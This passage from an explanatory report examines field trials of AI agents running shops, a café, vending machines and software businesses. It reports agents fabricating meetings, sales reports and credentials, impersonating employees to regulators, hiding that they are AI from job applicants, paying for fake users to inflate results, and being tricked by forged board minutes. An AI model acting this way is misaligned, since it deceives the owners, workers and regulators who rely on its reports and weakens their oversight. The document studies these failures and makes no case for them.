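A 2025 review of the field evidence, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, found no measured difference in performance when AI took on managerial roles, but workers disliked it. In one experiment cited in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, however, an AI manager raised the performance of human teams through communication alone.

Average performance can hide problems that take longer to appear. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that people assumed the AI's outputs were correct, and that they talked less with managers and colleagues. "I miss the connections I had with managers or even other workers," one said. Those conversations are also how a company learns that an instruction makes no sense. An AI chief executive that received fewer complaints might conclude that all was well when it most needed to hear about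 problems.

Tests with simulated colleagues can show whether an agent weighs stated arguments sensibly, but not whether it could win the loyalty of people who expected to lose out from its decision. In Dai and colleagues' test, the simulated finance chief has no bonus at stake, states openly what would make them oppose the plan, and can't leave for a competitor. When the model cuts a unit's budget, no manager hides money or persuades a friend on the board to reverse the decision. A plan could therefore get full marks in the test and still fail in a real company because two unit heads resigned.

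Researchers could test more of this with real people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) randomly assigned each human leader to six teams of people. They predicted each team's result from its members' skills, and credited the leader if the teams consistently did better than predicted. An AI agent could lead teams in the same experiment, and its results could be compared directly with those of human leaders. The followers would still be volunteers in a short experiment, with no job or promotion at stake.

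## Real shops, vending machines and a café run by agents

Some people already have an AI agent as their manager. Since 2025, Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The money, customers and staff are real, so these field trials test fairly directly whether an agent can run a small business steadily. Andon Labs considers the vending machines a success, but neither the shop nor the café had turned a profit by autumn 2026.

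### An office shop with too many discounts

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so this part of the trial was a simulation.

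Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and other customers used those codes to argue their own prices down. It also gave some goods away. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came when it bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

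It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99% of its customers. At that discount, a drink that costs the shop $2 and is priced at $2.60 sells for $1.95, a loss of five cents. When the employee questioned the policy, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online.

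On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent several alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

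Claudius recovered after it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It wrote in its notes that the security team had met with it and explained the whole thing as a joke, but no such meeting had happened. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The episode did the shop little harm, but the agent went back to work with that false record in its memory.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It blamed many of Claudius's mistakes on missing tools and weak instructions, which it could improve.

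### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents on six models running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) puts their total sales at over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, from more than 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

That report covers models that are now old, but it shows how much the staff had to do. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold store credit at $1 for every $50. One customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay with that same credit. The agent estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs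 for guidance only after somebody questioned whether the happy hour was financially viable, and then cancelled the orders.

Other mistakes went no further because a person had to approve each purchase. Pranksters who copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order. Such checks don't catch every false statement, however. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, described it in detail, and stood by the claim when an Andon Labs founder challenged it. Another agent made up a safety inspection report.

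Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track. An owner might do the same with a human manager, but each reminder makes it harder to know how the agent would have done alone.

### A chief executive that said yes eight times out of nine

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the office shop during 2025. Claudius, the agent running it, moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in this second phase the agent also got customer records, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. The shop then rarely had a losing week, but it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

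Several of these changes overlapped, so nobody can say exactly how much each one contributed. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting either to a customer. Its prices went up and the delivery times it promised got longer, but both became realistic. A second agent, which designed and sold T-shirts, hats and other custom goods, also helped, probably because it left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Customers had meanwhile begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had not improved.

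Only one of the changes has published numbers, and its results are the least flattering. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, set sales targets and decided whether to approve requests to treat customers leniently. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests but granted about eight times as many.

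Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $15 each month, at a total cost of $350. After changes of this size, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, at a total cost of $490. The shop would give away more money despite cutting the number of discounts by 80%. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of its chief executive.

Seymour Cash had other weaknesses. It sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic rewrote the instructions. In one message about its quarterly sales target of $15,000, it reported sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for the following January, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in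 onion futures.

This is rare field evidence about an agent in an executive role. It's discouraging, but it comes from one agent that ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it supervised. Anthropic thinks the two shared blind spots. A different or stronger model might have caught more of Claudius's mistakes.

### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

Anthropic's own employees had been testing Claudius for months, so in late 2025 Anthropic handed it over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the agent started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

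Seymour Cash didn't prevent this. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, described how a colleague got around it with forged documents. In one, the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. Another was the minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions. The agents accepted the documents and made everything free.

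The agents' mistake was to believe that this board existed, since a chief executive should obey a real one. Similarly, an Anthropic employee had convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion in a poll to choose the chief executive's name. Claudius then announced that the colleague was the new chief executive. A better harness could prevent much of this by accepting changes of authority only from a verified account, so that a forged document would have no effect.

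By June 2026 the agents had become harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, and Vendo rejected it. But Vendo couldn't keep up with the volume of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Chief executives face competing requests all day, far more often than they face forged letters.

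Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said at the conference that the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". He didn't think humans could do much better than it was doing after a year. Lichtenberg gives no profit figures to support this, and no human has run a comparable machine in the same office. Petersson's claim is plausible, since a vending machine has few products and the agent's tools and instructions had been improved over that year.

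### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna's one instruction was to open a store and make a profit. Rent over the three years totals $270,000, and Luna's $100,000 would cover about 13 months of it.

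Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and instructs the employees on Slack. It also found painters online, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. During job interviews it didn't always mention that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it had no face.

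Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive, though Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, about things such as tinned seafood, greeting cards and shifts. According to the post, Luna asks a human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or when it is uncertain about strategy. If this is accurate, people still help with the strategic questions, which are the closest to a chief executive's own work.

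The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, which is hardly surprising because a new shop has to pay for decoration and stock before it sells anything. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. If half of each sale goes to suppliers, $500 of sales would cover the rent but leave nothing for wages. The $500 target therefore makes sense only as profit after paying suppliers, which would require sales of about $1,000 a day.

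Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which its owners thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In August, four months after the opening, Stan reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (t3n, 2026) reports that the shop was still doing poorly in September, though its employees were content.

Luna's early mistakes included ordering too many kinds of scented candle and scheduling too few people for the busy weekend hours. It was also slow to act on an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy when it set up the shop but lost track of it, and for months it just issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider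 whether the employee was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The employee may also have noticed that Luna was slow to act. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. Luna was too quick to recommend a replacement, choosing a candidate who had missed the first interview and might not have been qualified.

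Many human managers put off dismissals, so the delay alone doesn't show that an agent can't manage people. The forgotten policy is stronger evidence. Luna had made a sensible rule but needed a person to remind it that the rule existed, and a large company has thousands of such rules.

### A café with fewer than ten purchases a day

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager is an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* reports that Mona applied for the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers, advertised for baristas and interviewed them by phone. The baristas make the coffee and serve the customers. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby handles the till and technical problems, though she seldom visits.

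Ordering went badly from the start. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff warned that they would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, which made Mona forget earlier orders. That can explain a repeated order but not the eggs, because Mona had just designed the menu and should have known that nothing on it needed frying.

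A headline in the trade press announced that business had "boomed", but it was describing sales. The café's finances look worse when its sales and its remaining money appear side by side:

| Date (2026) | Sales | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) | Not reported |
| May | Over $5,700 since opening | Under $5,000 |
| June | Not reported | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor (about $1,700 of $28,000) |
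| November | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days | Not reported |

The sales for the first two weeks come from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, and the May figures come from AP (2026). BNT News' *Изкуствен интелект управлява изцяло кафене в Стокхолм*, which relays the AP report, gives the original budget as just over $21,000. The higher figure of 300,000 kronor comes from a screen in the café, which a reporter saw for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). By then Mona had spent 94% of the money. The screen counts from 15 March, a month before the café opened, so some of that spending was on setting up.

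The café seems to have lost the customers it needed to recover from its spending on equipment. In the spring it drew 50 to 80 people a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for Mona's language model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

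In the early figures, customers spent roughly 50 kronor each, so ten purchases would bring in about 500 kronor, or $50. A human manager's wages would probably exceed that. The model fees are a serious cost mainly because the café sells so little, and a busy café could easily afford them.

In the spring, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how it would run the café. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak found that Mona, relaxed before the change, now checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. When the reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, because Mona had not ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to open the door.

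Grzelczak praised Mona as a boss in other respects. It communicated well and let him add his own items to the menu, and he found the café nicer to work in than his previous workplaces. But Mona also messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his requests for leave and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Petersson said the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. Mona had set a good salary, and Andon Labs would have stepped in if it hadn't. More seriously, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators, which could get a manager fired from an ordinary company.

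### What real businesses add to the simulations

The designers of a simulation decide what can go wrong in it. They would probably not include forged board minutes, an illegal contract for onions or a delivery driver at a locked door. YC-Bench's simulated employees never leave or disagree with the agent, but one of Luna's human employees did something Luna had told them not to do. Real customers are better at persuading agents than most simulated ones are, because they can see what worked yesterday and tell their colleagues.

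The trials revealed weaknesses that would not have shown up in scores based on money. Claudius could have made a profit while treating a meeting that never happened as real, and Mona could have filled the café while writing to regulators under other people's names. The agents also did well at some tasks that looked difficult, such as hiring competent staff and dealing with contractors. One example is enough to show that an agent can do these things.

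One example isn't enough to tell whether an agent manages a shop better or worse than a person. New shops and cafés often lose money in their first months. If 60% of comparable businesses with human managers were still unprofitable after half a year, two such businesses would both be unprofitable 36% of the time. The losses at Andon Market and the café are therefore weak evidence that agents manage worse than people. The specific blunders are better evidence, but human shopkeepers also make blunders that go unreported.

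Publicity also makes the sales hard to interpret. Andon Market's website advertises its coverage in the *New York Times* and on television, and many of the café's first customers came out of curiosity. The café's trade has fallen since the spring, which suggests that curiosity accounted for much of it, although the bare menu probably contributed to the fall. In other ways the trials are harder than running an ordinary business. Office workers at AI companies enjoyed tricking Claudius, and few vending machines face daily attempts at fraud. The owners' aims also differ from an ordinary shopkeeper's. "We're not pushing sales," someone at Andon Market told Axios (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

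Human help has the opposite effect and is harder to measure. People at Andon Labs have approved purchases, cancelled bad orders, reminded agents of their goals and prompted Luna to look up its policy. They also guarantee the employees' wages, so a barista who works for Mona runs much less risk than one whose pay depends on the café's takings. This is the right way to treat the employees, but it means the trials don't show whether people would keep working for an AI manager that could run out of money to pay them.

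A better trial would open perhaps 20 small shops with the same budget and similar rents, and randomly assign half to agents and half to experienced human managers. Customers would not know which shops the agents ran. The organisers would record every human intervention and how long it took, and publish the accounts after two years. At $100,000 a shop, the trial would cost about $2 million before any sales, which is far more than Andon Labs' current trials cost but small compared with what AI companies spend on a new model.

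Even if the agents won such a contest, it would be little evidence that they could run a large company. Petersson estimated in June that agents could already run a vending machine business and were perhaps two years from running something like Walmart, which has about two million employees. But he also said that they do better at simpler operations, and his own trials support this. The vending machines improved over a year, while a café with a handful of staff ran out of cinnamon buns.

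## Software businesses run by agents

In two well-documented attempts to run a software business, agents handled the software but failed to find anyone who would pay for it. Such a business should still suit an agent better than a café does, because it has no stock to store or deliveries to receive, and most of the work is writing code, emails or advertisements. An extra customer costs little to serve, so a popular app can make a lot of money quickly. Huang's example of an app that earns a fortune and then loses its popularity is therefore most plausible in software.

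### A start-up with agents for executives

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely by agents, and made a season of his podcast *Shell Game* about it. He told Masters of Scale that he had become curious because of talk about a billion-dollar start-up with one human in it. Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had speculated that such a company would soon exist. Ratliff hoped to go further by "extracting the human also", he said in KUAF's *'Shell Game' host Evan Ratliff on what AI means for human storytelling* (2026).

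The journalist who created the startup did not manage to extract himself from running it. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that the journalist shared the job of chief executive with an agent called Kyle. Among the other agents, Ash ran technology and the product, Megan ran sales and marketing, Tyler was a junior salesman, and Jennifer headed human resources. Each agent could have its own email address, Slack account and phone number through Lindy.AI, a platform for setting up AI employees.

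The company's app, Sloth Surf, procrastinates for its users. A user picks a distraction, such as celebrity gossip, and says how long they would like to waste on it. An agent browses the web for them and emails them a summary. The agents had a working prototype within three months, though only when Ratliff kept their work highly structured. The app attracted thousands of early users, according to Kenh14's *Công ty toàn AI vẫn cần con người*, a Vietnamese account of the experiment. But as of 6 May 2026, the company had earned nothing, and Kyle had pitched to investors without success.

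Ratliff's biggest problem was that the agents made things up. Ash once gave him a detailed report that mobile performance was up 40%, when no development work had been done. Kyle claimed to have a degree from Stanford and said the company had raised a seven-figure investment. These inventions stayed in the agents' memories, and the agents later recalled them as fact. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, did the same with its imaginary security meeting, but the false entries at HurumoAI were about the product and the company's money.

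Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. If each statement has an independent 10% chance of being false, a report with ten statements is entirely true only 35% of the time. The reader can't tell which statements are false, so he has to check all ten. Ratliff found that being the only human executive made more work for him because of this checking. An agent in his position would have to do the same checking or plan next month's work around false reports, such as a 40% improvement that never happened.

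The agents were also bad at judging when to work and when to stop. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down. At that rate, a month of nonstop planning would have cost nearly $11,000. At other times they did nothing unless he prompted them. The simulated companies had both problems too, but a simulation ends on a fixed date, while in Ratliff's company someone had to notice and step in.

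HurumoAI also had a human intern, Julia, who reported to Megan. The agents gave her tasks, then forgot they had done so. Jennifer once sent her 11 messages in a minute to ask how she was. Megan dismissed her by voicemail, then contacted her on Slack as if she still worked there. Even so, Julia said she felt less judged by the agents than she would by human colleagues, and more comfortable sharing ideas with them. The barista at the Stockholm café also found things to like about his AI manager. Two people are too few to generalise from, and both knew they were in an experiment.

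Ratliff told Scientific American that, apart from him, all of HurumoAI's co-founders and employees were agents. But according to Kenh14, a computer science student at Stanford built the company's technical architecture and managed the agents' memory systems, which the agents couldn't handle themselves. Because one person directed the agents and another maintained them, HurumoAI was closer to a human-led company with unreliable staff than to a company run by AI. Its lack of revenue is weak evidence against agents in general, since many start-ups earn nothing in their first year and Ratliff began with 2025 technology. His podcast and the press coverage also publicised the app, so its users didn't come from the agents' work alone.

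### One day, $350 and five new users

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how Bottleneck Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, nicknamed Saul, in charge of an existing business for 24 hours in July 2026. The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs told Saul to "Grow this business as much as possible, now" and gave it its own computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account, $100 on a payment card and unlimited tokens.

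GutCheck ended the day with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 in cash. Saul had started well. It reviewed the app's money, users and subscriptions, found several parts of the code to improve, and made some legitimate changes. It then decided that finding customers was a better use of its time than engineering, which was probably right for an app with 61 users.

But Saul could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. Its most respectable attempt at selling was an email asking Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed within a few hours. When a check for bots then blocked Saul from the forum, it asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he agreed.

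As the deadline approached, Saul's conduct got worse. It sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had signed up to test the app. It also ordered a $99.50 campaign in which 50 testers would try GutCheck and get an incentive to buy a subscription, so it was paying people to become customers to make the figures look better. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a reasonable offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free.

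This fits the high rate of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also a problem for an owner who wants to judge an agent by its results. Fifty paid testers would have almost doubled the number of users, and an owner who looked only at the total might have given Saul a bigger budget.

Bottleneck Labs gave the day's loss as $447, but Saul's cash fell by only $99.50, the price of the tester campaign. Saul never had $447, so the larger figure must include something that Bottleneck Labs paid for separately. The remaining $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model. Saul's prompts totaled 320.7 million tokens that day, so the price would be about $1.08 per million. That is believable for an agent that resends much of the same text at every step, because providers usually charge less for repeated text. If this guess is right, the model cost three and a half times as much as everything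 Saul bought.

By that calculation, each of the five new users cost about $89. None of them paid anything, and even a user paying $4.99 a year would take almost 18 years to cover that cost.

Still, the trial is weak evidence of whether an agent could make GutCheck profitable. Bottleneck Labs ran it only once. A human founder with $350 and one day would probably have earned nothing either, and five people might have found the app without any help. The bank's system for issuing cards did not work properly, and the computer ran out of memory and froze for three of the 24 hours. Saul never noticed that its web browser was using up the memory. The instruction to grow "now" also encouraged short-term tricks. Saul's decision to buy fake demand is better evidence than the zero revenue, because no equipment fault forced it.

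Websites that try to keep bots out were an obstacle at HurumoAI too. LinkedIn quickly banned all the agents except Kyle, and banned him as well after he had gathered more than 300 connections. A person could have opened those accounts in minutes, so the bans don't show that the agents were bad at selling. These rules exist because people don't want machines to sell to them in bulk, and the rules will probably get stricter as agents multiply. Unless the rules are relaxed, an agent with an app to sell will often need a human to lend it an identity.

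### Three businesses that Skyfall bought

Skyfall AI, the company behind the simulated amusement park, avoided having to find first customers by buying businesses that already had some. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, put an AI in charge and double the revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). People would handle only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes.

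BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall wanted a company whose owner ran it alone or with at most five workers, who would get a "generous departure package". Co-founder Sam Pasupalak acknowledged that the technology cannot replace people at managing human relationships. An AI running a business without employees would avoid most of that work, so even complete success would not show whether it could lead a company with thousands of employees.

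By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three businesses and handed them to Steve, its network of agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, gives mixed early results, which come from Skyfall itself:

| Business | Time under Steve | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over two months | Up 127.7% |
| Second | Over two months | 3% below its level at purchase |
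| Third | One week | Too early to assess |

The first result is the best commercial figure so far for a business run by agents, and if it lasts, Skyfall AI will have met its July target early. How impressive it is depends on the dollar amount, which the company left out of its announcement. Steve has added over $25,000 a month if the business used to take in $20,000, but only about $640 if it used to take in $500, and a single new customer could account for a gain that small.

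The figure is also for revenue, not profit, and a company can raise its revenue by spending more on advertisements than they bring in. Skyfall says the growth came over the last quarter, but Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have begun before Steve took over. A new human owner who paid attention to a neglected product might have achieved as much. Nobody outside the company appears to have audited the accounts.

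Skyfall says the second business's revenue has "stabilized" after five years of decline and that new customers are arriving. This is an improvement only if revenue was falling faster before. A fall of 3% in two months is about 17% a year, so if the business had been shrinking at that rate, Steve has so far made no difference. If it had been shrinking by 40% a year, revenue would have dropped about 8% in two months, and Steve has slowed the decline.

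People also have a larger role than the July plan suggested. A human owner now sets the direction of each business and approves the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a program checks the proposed action against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. This arrangement may be temporary, since *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) describes a plan to reduce human involvement gradually. For now, Steve is more like a general manager with an active owner than an independent chief executive.

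The arrangement is sensible, and it would have stopped several of the disasters with Andon Labs' vending machines. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, because if the owner turned down Steve's three worst ideas, the owner deserves part of the credit for the 127.7%. A list of every proposal the owner rejected or changed, with the likely cost of each, would show how much credit the owner deserves.

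Steve recovered from a mistake during a website update. The agent responsible for growth and the engineering agent kept passing the job back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to make the change. Steve then altered its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Its ability to break a loop and prevent the next one is a real advance, because HurumoAI's agents stopped planning their outing only when Ratliff cut them off. Avoiding fatal errors over several years would require many such repairs, including some for mistakes less obvious than a job left undone.

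Skyfall has set aside another $2 million to buy five more start-ups. It also plans a public dashboard for each business, showing its goals, figures and decisions but not its name. This would keep Skyfall from showing only the successes, but outsiders could not easily check the figures because they would not know which companies' customers to ask.

### Human founders behind "autonomous" companies

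Geoff Teehan, a product designer with three decades of experience, had a much bigger hit. One weekend in February, he used AI tools to build Color, a browser game in which players try to recreate colours from memory. He had little programming experience but had a polished game online within hours. After he posted about it on the social network Threads, people played it half a million times in a few days, and popular streamers then spread it further. BetaKit's *Meet the father-son duo* reports that Color and four later games have reached 26 million completed plays without paid marketing.

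The game is close to Huang's example of a small app that suddenly becomes popular, and AI let one person build it in a weekend. But Teehan had the idea, launched the game and told people about it, and friends in product design helped it spread. The game was free, and by March he was paying a lot to keep it running. A chatbot forecast that it could earn "in the low millions" a year. Teehan and his son plan to make money from advertising, though BetaKit cautions that millions of dollars a year may be hard to reach.

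Swan AI has a stronger claim to commercial success. Its co-founder Amos Bar-Joseph calls it an autonomous business, and Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR* puts its annual recurring revenue at nearly $1 million after roughly a year. That would be a good result for three people, but all three are founders and Bar-Joseph had already built and sold two other companies, so the obvious explanation is an experienced founder with good tools. The founders aim for $10 million per employee and, with nearly $1 million among the three of them, have reached about 3% of that.

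The revenue figure comes from the founder and is probably projected from a single month. Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying the latest month's subscription revenue by 12, so $1 million means about $83,000 in one month. This calculation assumes that every customer stays for a year. If 5% of them left each month and nobody replaced them, only 54% would remain after 12 months. A business could therefore report $1 million in annual recurring revenue without ever having taken in $1 million.

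Businesses described as "autonomous" often depend more on people than the word suggests. The press release *14.ai Emerges from Stealth, Launching the World’s First AI-Native Customer Service Agency* (2026) calls GloGlo the first fully autonomous consumer brand, with AI in charge of product development and operations. But it also says that one founder's experience of type 1 diabetes shaped the brand, so a human supplied at least part of the idea. The launch announcement also isn't evidence of sales.

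Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how misleading such descriptions can be. According to Oreskovic (2026), the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the agents there, which were supposedly talking to each other on their own. There were as many as 1.5 million agents, or about 88 for each person.

A company with one human and many agents should count as human-led until somebody shows otherwise. The person usually picks the product, notices when something is wrong and decides when to change course. The simulations suggest that these parts of the job are the hardest for agents. The founder could test this by going away for six months and leaving the agents in charge. If the company grew as fast as before, the founder would have a good case that the agents run it.

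A project built on OpenClaw, the agent platform Huang probably had in mind, would have to meet the same standard. It would strongly support his example if the agent had chosen the product and found the buyers itself, and if somebody independent had checked the payments. A screenshot of a month's revenue would not be enough, since Saul was willing to pay for customers after less than a day.

### Ten winners among 100,000 agents

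Even a hit that met this standard could be luck, as in the earlier example of 100,000 equally able agents that launch one app each. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hit, instead of 1 in 100,000, we should expect 10 hits. There is a better than 97% chance of between 4 and 17 hits, and only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of none. So success stories are almost certain to appear, and could each come with a plausible account of why the agent's strategy worked, while the other 99,990 or so launches would go unreported.

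The agents might not be equally able, in which case a hit does tell us something. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 are skilled and have ten times the usual chance, or 1 in 1,000. They will produce about one hit between them, and the 99,000 ordinary agents will produce about 9.9. The chance that a given winner is skilled is therefore 1 ÷ 10.9, or about 9%. Further hits by the same agent would be much more convincing:

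| Hits in a row | Chance that the agent is skilled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

If all 100,000 agents launched two apps each, the chance that even one of them had two hits would be about 1 in 500. An owner looking for a skilled agent would learn more from smaller, more frequent results, such as how many customers renew each month.

Skyfall's first business raises the same question on a smaller scale. If a small online business has a 10% chance of doubling its revenue in a quarter, whoever runs it, the chance that at least one of two such businesses doubles is 19%. With eight, the number Skyfall will own if it buys five more, the chance is 57%. The average result across all eight would be better evidence than the best single result.

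Running a company also takes different skills from producing hits. When Teehan's game took off, he needed a better technical foundation, advertising to bring in money, and more games on the same themes, and he asked his son for help. An agent whose first app succeeded by luck would face the same work without having shown that it could do any of it.

Somebody could still make money from a large number of mediocre agents. If each attempt cost $447, as Saul's day apparently did, 100,000 attempts would cost $44.7 million. Ten hits earning about $4.5 million each would cover this. Venture capital firms also expect a few successes to pay for many failures. However, 100,000 new apps would compete for the same users' attention, so the chance of a hit would probably fall as more people tried this. The owner of all the agents might still do well, but on the figures above, a company that hired one of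 the ten winners as its chief executive would have a 9% chance of getting a skilled one.

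## Agents inside large companies, and who answers for decisions

There is no well-documented case of a large company in which an agent sets strategy, allocates capital or chooses senior managers. Sam Altman of OpenAI evidently knew of none in November 2025, when he said it would be to his shame "if OpenAI is not the first big company run by an AI CEO". *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, in The Business Times, quotes him and reports that he could see himself staying on as the public face of a largely automated company, because workers might not accept an AI that could hire and fire them.

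Probably no large company has put an AI agent in charge, since there are no known examples. Such a company would look much like any other from outside, so one could in principle already exist without the public knowing. But many employees would have to keep the secret, and a company that sells AI would have every reason to publicize it.

### Chief executives in name

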